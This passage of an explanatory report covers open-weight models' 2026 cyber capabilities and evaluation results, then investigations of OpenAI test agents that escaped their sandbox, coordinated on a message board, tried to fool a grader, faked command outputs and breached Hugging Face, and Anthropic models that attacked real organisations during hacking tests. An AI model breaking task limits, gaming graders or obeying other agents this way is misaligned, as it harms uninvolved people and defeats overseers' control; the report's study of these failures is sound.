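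OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table shows eight as adopted and one as only partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. That one concerns the criteria for "High". OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's model card also lists three high-urgency recommendations that it did not implement. METR regards all six of its own high-urgency recommendations as at least partly addressed, so some of the three may have come from the other reviewers, or the two organisations may count differently.

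The cyber result depends on two comparisons, that gpt-oss was no better than o3 and that o3 was below "High". Readers can check the first against published scores, but without the missing criteria they have to trust OpenAI's judgement on the second.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it did remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

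### From removable refusals to release decisions

The study's approach implies that if anyone with the weights can remove an open-weight model's refusals without greatly reducing its ability, the developer should decide whether to release it based on what it can do without refusals. Release is also permanent, because the developer can't recall copies or repair safeguards that someone has removed.

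Even if few criminals could retrain a large model, only one person has to do it and publish the result for others to download. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already published altered versions of many open-weight models.

Running a very large model is more of an obstacle. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Many people who want a model of that size will rent it from a hosting company, which can choose to add classifiers and monitoring. Trained refusals may also discourage casual misuse of the unmodified model. These are reasons to keep training models to refuse, but neither a host's safeguards nor trained refusals protect against an attacker with a private copy and the hardware to run it.

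The developer of a closed model controls every copy that customers use, so it makes sense to judge the model with its production safeguards in place, as long as they work. Testing it without them is still useful because it measures the ability that the safeguards have to contain.

### What open-weight models can do in 2026

The gpt-oss scores are now out of date. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

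The size of the gap depended on the kind of task. On 70 short exercises in particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On ranges, which test longer attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short exercises. It also can't tell whether a model that stops partway through a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is losing track of a long job.

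CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixed it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The table also includes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the two institutes assessed together later in July.

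| Model | Weights | ExploitBench milestones reached | Difficult capture-the-flag exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The scores for Kimi K3 and the other models come from two assessments that do not match exactly: GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the later one. The milestone scores also make the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models look smaller than it is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

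The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2's attempts ended at step 11, Kimi K3's at step 17, and those of the most capable US models at step 28.5. Kimi K3 was further behind the US models than the step counts indicate because, as TechInformed points out, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

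Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The other nine must have averaged only about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of ten attempts. Even so, less than a year earlier neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's ranges without hints, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

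Progress has been uneven. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI found it only modestly better at cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the closest thing so far to a full-scale trial of data filtering in cybersecurity. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice environments while keeping its general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it did better than its predecessor.

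By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was not far from the frontier despite filtering. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI tested it on three new ranges with stronger security measures, and it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither finished the hardest range. AISI judges that the gap between openly available models and the frontier has "broadly held" since July, while openly available models have become more capable.

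### What a gap of a few months means

A gap in months does not by itself indicate a difference in skill. AISI also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of human expert work. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months at 80% reliability. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

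At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader could handle tasks about 55% as long (2 to the power of −4/4.7), and a model seven months behind could handle tasks about 36% as long. This conversion is rough, since AISI measured the gap on other tests and newer closed models have improved faster than the estimate. But it shows why a gap can shrink in months without shrinking in ability when progress is speeding up.

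AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A few months is not long for an organisation that has to replace old software or find the staff to fix it.

The published gap also doesn't account for the safeguards on closed models. The two institutes tested closed US models with their production safeguards switched off, to measure as much of their ability as possible, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards gets less from a closed model than its test score suggests, so a somewhat weaker open-weight model may be more useful to them.

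### Compliance depends on how the task looks

The 2026 evaluators rarely needed versions with refusals removed, because the open-weight models seldom refused. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short exercise but completed it within a few repeat attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest why. The model refused most of 30 single requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which had no such framing. The exploit-building tasks probably demanded more skill, so the refusals evidently depended more on the stated purpose than on how dangerous the ability was.

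Researchers had found the same pattern in earlier closed models. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests for help with techniques attackers commonly use. They wrote two versions of each, one worded as a neutral technical question and one that stated the malicious intent. They compared both with 40 blunt requests from an existing test of harmful behaviour.

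| Model | Answered blunt requests | Answered requests with stated intent | Answered neutral requests | Answered neutral requests correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

These models are long out of date. The stated-intent requests also left out some technical detail, so the difference between the columns is not due to wording alone. Many of the neutral requests had innocent uses, and refusing them would have frustrated honest users. Still, a developer that tested only the stated-intent requests would have concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 92% of requests for help with attacks, even though it answered 93% of the neutral ones.

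CAISI did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. Its safeguard results for open-weight models cover only what a person can get by prompting, so CAISI treats them as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse those models. For exploit-building, the bound may already be close to the true figure, because a model that never refuses these requests would not comply more often with its refusals removed. Removing refusals could make a large difference on overtly malicious requests.

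### Marginal risk

Developers who release open weights often argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. If an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding a new one would barely hinder attackers and would deny defenders a useful tool. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

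This is a reasonable argument about a single release, provided the developer compares the model with the right alternatives. Wallace and colleagues did so for biology, where existing open-weight models matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss on most tests. They did not retrain those rivals to be dangerous, which would probably have raised the rivals' scores, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. For cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so the study doesn't establish how much hacking ability gpt-oss added to what was already available for download.

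The choice of comparison also matters for Moonshot's policy. The company aims not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the policy allows an open-weight release to match the ability of any existing closed model. But closed models come with account checks and monitoring, and Anthropic offers its newest Mythos model only to organisations that apply for access. An open-weight model with the same ability would greatly increase what an unvetted person can get, even though it would not extend the frontier.

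Small increases can also add up. If developers accept any release that scores no more than five points above the best open-weight model, six such releases could raise the score by 30 points, although none would look significant when it came out. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is regardless of what else exists. A test of marginal risk needs a fixed upper limit as well, and developers have to publish that limit if outsiders are to check it.

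Test scores also don't reflect changes in cost. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a roughly 45-fold difference at the developers' advertised prices. On scores alone, DeepSeek's model added little to what Opus 4.5 could do. But for someone who wants to attack thousands of targets, the price could matter more than a small difference in ability.

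### Does ability in a test amount to risk?

In February 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at Cisco Systems, argued that evaluators were confusing ability with risk. Assessing risk requires estimating how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm would follow, and a benchmark score provides only part of what is needed for the first estimate. Attackers adopt a tool if it reduces their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires less expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

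Phishing was the main example. Language models could write convincing fraudulent emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. One industry group recorded a sharp drop in attacks after a provider of free web domains closed. The difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited phishing, so a test of writing skill measured the wrong thing.

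Lukošiūtė and Swanda reached a similar conclusion about their own 100 requests, rating the risk as moderate. The models answered about 90% of the requests and were correct about half the time, but the help mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some expertise.

They also said they would be more concerned by a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or by openly available tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. The 2026 results are close to the second. "The Last Ones" starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, and Kimi K3 completed every remaining step in one of ten attempts. This weakens the specific conclusion from 2025 more than the general argument that doing something in a test is different from doing it to a victim.

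Evaluators have since adopted some of what the two recommended. AISI now reports costs, which make a low success rate look less reassuring. It estimated that a full-length run on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2. If a model succeeded once in ten attempts at that price, a completed attack would cost about $460 on average, compared with about 20 hours of an expert's time. But on a real network, each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

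The tests have been least realistic in how they represent defenders. In July, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and "The Last Ones" contains a path deliberately left for the attacker to find. The new ranges in December had stronger security measures but still did not separate Kimi K3.1 Pro from Claude Mythos 5. Another recommendation is to compare a model's help with what an attacker could do using existing tools, but the institutes still mainly compare models with one another.

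Lukošiūtė and Swanda considered the reply that broad testing works as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up. Later events support that reply. In tests of long attacks, models went from no success to occasional success in under a year. OpenAI went from having no model above "High" in cybersecurity to delaying a model, Astra, over critical hacking abilities. The tests showed that ability was growing before anyone could know how often attackers would use it.

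Even a realistic cyber range measures only attacks that the evaluators tell the model to carry out. They choose the target and provide the initial access, so the scores can't be used to predict whether a model will attack a system that nobody named, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

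## OpenAI's models with reduced refusals and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, models taking a capability test run by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack the company. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". Later evidence suggests that habits the models had picked up in training and the absence of other safeguards, which OpenAI had left off, contributed at least as much to the intrusion as the reduced refusals did.

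### The test and its safeguards

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent (a model that can run programs and work through many steps by itself) a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working exploit and retrieve a "flag" as proof, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions limited agents to the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

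OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off its production classifiers. It also left out the production system prompt, which encourages a model to stay within bounds, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI had software for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts, but did not run it during these tests.

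To make this safe, OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and did not intend the agents to communicate. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal service that fetched packages from the internet for them. But they all shared the same copy of Artifactory, which could connect to the internet.

About 95% of the agents involved in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The research model was similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

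### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The behaviour began two months earlier, in training tasks unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent working on a spreadsheet on 8 May found that the files it needed were online, where it could not reach them. It tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking if anyone had a file it was missing. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet.

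OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings.

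By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them for the others. Over the next three days, agents combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. In its reconstruction, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026). The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at other services.

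Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. The Record reports that Hugging Face's staff had to investigate with an open-weight model because other AI services blocked their forensic work. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems. The agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters by the time staff began shutting the tests down. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and both companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI therefore learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it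 had ended, and only because agents later set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed events on the message board from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

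Most of the agents on the board were stuck. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

*(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

Many of the 198 targets that OpenAI's models never solved were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that for 30% to 40% of all targets, the specified flaw does not allow the exploit that the task requires. This is more than the 22% left unsolved, possibly because OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag no matter how the agent had obtained it.

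Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI was not checking how the agents obtained them. But the agents did not know this. Some had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way to fool this grader.

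The agents' search for a way around this check led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI's July statement described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents mostly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts (an agent could have several motives). The grader was the main motive for about 60 agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

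Agents also faked the results of commands in at least 7% of the transcripts. These all appear to be small trials of a technique for deceiving the grader. Wijk and colleagues found little sign that agents were trying to hide from people, but they found a good deal of reasoning about how to get past automated security checks at both companies.

Cooperation made the agents more capable than they would have been alone. One agent coordinated hundreds of others across several projects, and some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. An agent that had run out of ideas could pass its notes to another with more computing time left.

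### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that noted in its reasoning that others on the board were breaking into Hugging Face's servers. It called this "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Other agents tried to stop the transfer of private data.

More often, agents had misgivings but carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its task was impossible, and concluded, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent told it to go ahead, which it treated as permission.

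Scruples had more effect on particular tactics. An agent with access to a stolen email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

Neither investigation gives a total for the agents that declined. The tens of thousands that never found the board can't be counted as declining, because they never faced the choice. Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which sent an alert.

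### Did the models do what they were asked?

Some security experts thought the problem lay in the instructions, because OpenAI had told the model to succeed at hacking and it found a way to do so. "The model here was doing what it was asked," said Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and Alan Woodward agreed. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, called the break-in a "quirky (but rational) plan" for reaching the goal OpenAI had set. He pointed out that ExploitGym's creators had often seen agents use a flaw other than the intended one.

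Alternatively, the models may have known the limits of the task and broken them to get a higher score. That would be reward hacking, and clearer instructions would help much less than if the models had misunderstood the task.

The published evidence favours reward hacking. The instructions ruled out other methods, and the agents discussed that restriction at length because they were trying to get around it. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question, so some agents in other transcripts may have been confused. But OpenAI reached the same conclusion from its own review, and calls the behaviour misaligned.

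The ExploitGym paper, which Newport discusses, shows that agents often ignore the required method, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were following instructions. It also suggests that the first step was unremarkable. Exploiting the wrong flaw in a practice target harms nobody, and an evaluator might admire it. Attacking another company is far more serious, but a series of similar shortcuts can lead an agent to do it.

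The sceptics are right that some agents were doing what they had been asked, but the requests came from other agents, which weren't entitled to make them. Once agents reached the board, they sent one another requests and assignments. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. About a quarter of the 100 agents in the motive analysis joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were dividing up the labour.

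### What training had rewarded

NYU Tandon professor Justin Cappos gives a more general explanation in the school's *What Went Wrong*: models pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. OpenAI's findings suggest a worse problem, because its training had sometimes rewarded models for using forbidden means.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test set-up, copied the original and received a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time there. Training rewarded both agents, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

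OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during training. Unauthorised contact between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this contact came from legitimate teamwork training, which taught models that working with other agents is useful.

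The research model had also been in training while the first message board was running, so it may have learned from experience that Artifactory could provide both internet access and help. OpenAI's account is persuasive because it explains why agents turned to that service so quickly, but its evidence is correlations within training runs. Nobody has published an experiment that removes these rewards and shows that the behaviour disappears.

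Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Some of that increase could reflect having more time to find it, but the agents' persistence also made matters worse. They rarely gave up, and neither the task nor their training gave them a good reason to. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

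### How much did reduced refusals matter?

It is unclear what OpenAI meant by "reduced cyber refusals", because it has not explained how it reduced them. The phrase could mean that OpenAI retrained the models to refuse less, as it did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, or only that the classifiers were off. OpenAI's August documents refer more vaguely to reduced safeguards.

The outside investigation supports the second meaning for Sol. Wijk and colleagues say it was not a helpful-only model, and they mention only the missing cyber classifiers. If Sol's trained refusals were intact, they did not prevent the attack. A model that refuses nearly every direct request for an attack, as Sol did in OpenAI's own test, may still join one while doing another task.

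Less is known about the research model, which did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues understand that it was not helpful-only either, but OpenAI removed some details of its training from their report to protect intellectual property. OpenAI also writes that research workloads often lack production safeguards "such as safety classifiers and model training". The research model may therefore have had less safety training of every kind, including training to respect the limits of a task as well as training to refuse harmful requests.

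Refusal training could have mattered at two points. A model with full refusals might have declined the ExploitGym tasks at the start, which would have prevented the incident. This seems unlikely, because models seldom refuse practice exercises. Refusals could also have worked later, when agents read messages asking them to help attack a real company. The agents that declined to help behaved roughly as refusal training is meant to make them behave. Stronger training might have led more agents to decline, especially if it had taught them to treat a request from another agent as warily as one from a stranger.

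Refusal training would have done little about the original problem. The agent with the spreadsheet and the one that asked for a missing file were both trying to finish harmless tasks by going outside their boundaries. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful. To avoid this behaviour, it has to notice that its own next step is off limits. Most of the alignment training that OpenAI has announced since August concerns the second skill: stopping safely, staying within permissions and distrusting unauthorised instructions.

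The table sets out what OpenAI has published about each layer of protection.

| Safeguard | During the test | OpenAI's evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | "Reduced", by an undisclosed method | None published |
| Production classifiers | Off | Would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers |
| Production system prompt and surrounding software | Replaced by lighter versions | Can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure over 100-fold |
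| Auto-review | Off | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Not running | Would have alerted staff over a day before the breach |
| Sandbox | On | Failed when agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory |

Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not assess this. The classifiers are a poor guide to what went wrong, because they would have flagged the legitimate exercise as well as the attack.

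The claim about monitoring also needs some caution, because it concerns the system OpenAI runs now, which it revised after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

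A proper test of the effect of refusals would run the same model on the same tasks with its refusal training intact and with it reduced, changing nothing else. OpenAI has not published such a test. The nearest available comparison is Anthropic's incidents, in which the models kept their safety training, but those involved different models and tasks.

### The hundredfold result

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the simple, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the prompt and harness from its products. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Using the production prompt and harness could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99%.

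This result is encouraging for companies that use OpenAI's products, and it fits what xAI and Anthropic found about system prompts. But the test changed the prompt and the harness together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't restore refusal training, so even if the prompt had a large effect, refusals could have added a lot or hardly anything.

OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case rather than the average. It gives no starting rate or number of runs. Its documents are also inconsistent about which harness it used. The blog post credits ChatGPT's harness, while the technical report names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

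OpenAI also does not say which model it tested. It shut down the research model and restricted access to it in late July, and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use it. OpenAI may therefore have run the new evaluation on Sol or another model. If so, the results are weaker evidence about the model that led the attack, which had unusual training in persistence.

The number of agents also makes the result less reassuring. A hundredfold reduction in participants would have left about seven of the 700. That might have prevented the attack, since much of it depended on cooperation. But a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first method for extracting data from the company's servers. Others joined because it had posted its discoveries. When agents can share what they find, the chance that at least one breaks the rules matters more than the average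 rate, and among tens of thousands of agents, even a very low rate produces a few that do.

A prompt is also easy to leave out. OpenAI had a production prompt in July but did not use it, because research tests normally run with something simpler. The result therefore supports using such prompts in tests of ability too, at least where the test does not need the model to ignore its limits. In ExploitGym, the goal is to attack a named target, which a model can do while following an instruction to leave other systems alone.

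### What outsiders were able to check

By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed account of the attack, while OpenAI had published only a short list of updates (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August, the same day the independent report appeared.

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine researchers and read unedited transcripts, including the models' chains of thought. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

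OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts. When they tried to trace a sample of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could find the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. They asked for more transcripts, and by the final visit had enough to cover over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have missed most of the participants.

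OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered what the agents did and why, but not how the behaviour developed in training or whether safeguards would have worked. Nearly all the evidence the investigators reviewed dated from 7 to 13 July, so they could not confirm OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May or of the later attack on its own systems. They had no access to the research model and could not rerun it with different safeguards.

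OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest. They say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they point out. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

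The investigators could not read millions of words of transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught several errors, and found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

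## Incidents in which safety training was left in place

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems while taking hacking tests. At least three of the four models had kept their safety training, including their trained refusals. The Hugging Face intrusion left open whether models with intact refusals would have held back, and these incidents bear on that question.

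### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents by the next day. It announced them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

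The first search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by Claude models. When Anthropic later tested one of its regular monitors, which also uses Claude, the monitor failed to flag the most serious of the four incidents.

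All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built for Anthropic. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic had left off its classifiers and usual monitoring to measure what the models could do.

In July, Anthropic said that the three models it then knew about had their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. The fourth was an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training finished, and Anthropic has not said how much safety training it received.

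### What each model did when its target looked real

Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. Its task was to break into a fictional company, and it chose to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Early in the run, it wrote that this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took to be fake.

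Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions to get the package published, and at one point looked for money to pay for a service it needed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

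Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and attacked it anyway. It was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing to find it, the model discovered a real company with almost the same name, which it attacked in all four runs of the exercise. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network.

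An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model ran checks on whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica. It then attacked neighbouring machines, which it took for other contestants' targets, and got into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

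The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, it hardly ever considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise, and it never considered whether it had permission.

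### From an operational failure to a failure of alignment

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its prompts had told the models they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

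By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, which the full assessment of 9 September calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the models believed, because its only evidence was what they had written.

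A model that writes "this is a simulation" before an attack may be giving its real reason or an excuse for something it would have done anyway. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to change the evidence about whether it is a simulation and see if the model's action changes too.

Even in its revised assessment, Anthropic maintains that all the models kept to their assigned task, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. It considers the behaviour in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack.

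METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first agreement ran for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a separate, lighter review based only on that August report.

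### Restarting the runs with different evidence

Anthropic tested its models' stated beliefs by resampling, in which researchers restart a run from a chosen point, edit what the model has seen, and count how often the model still takes the harmful action.

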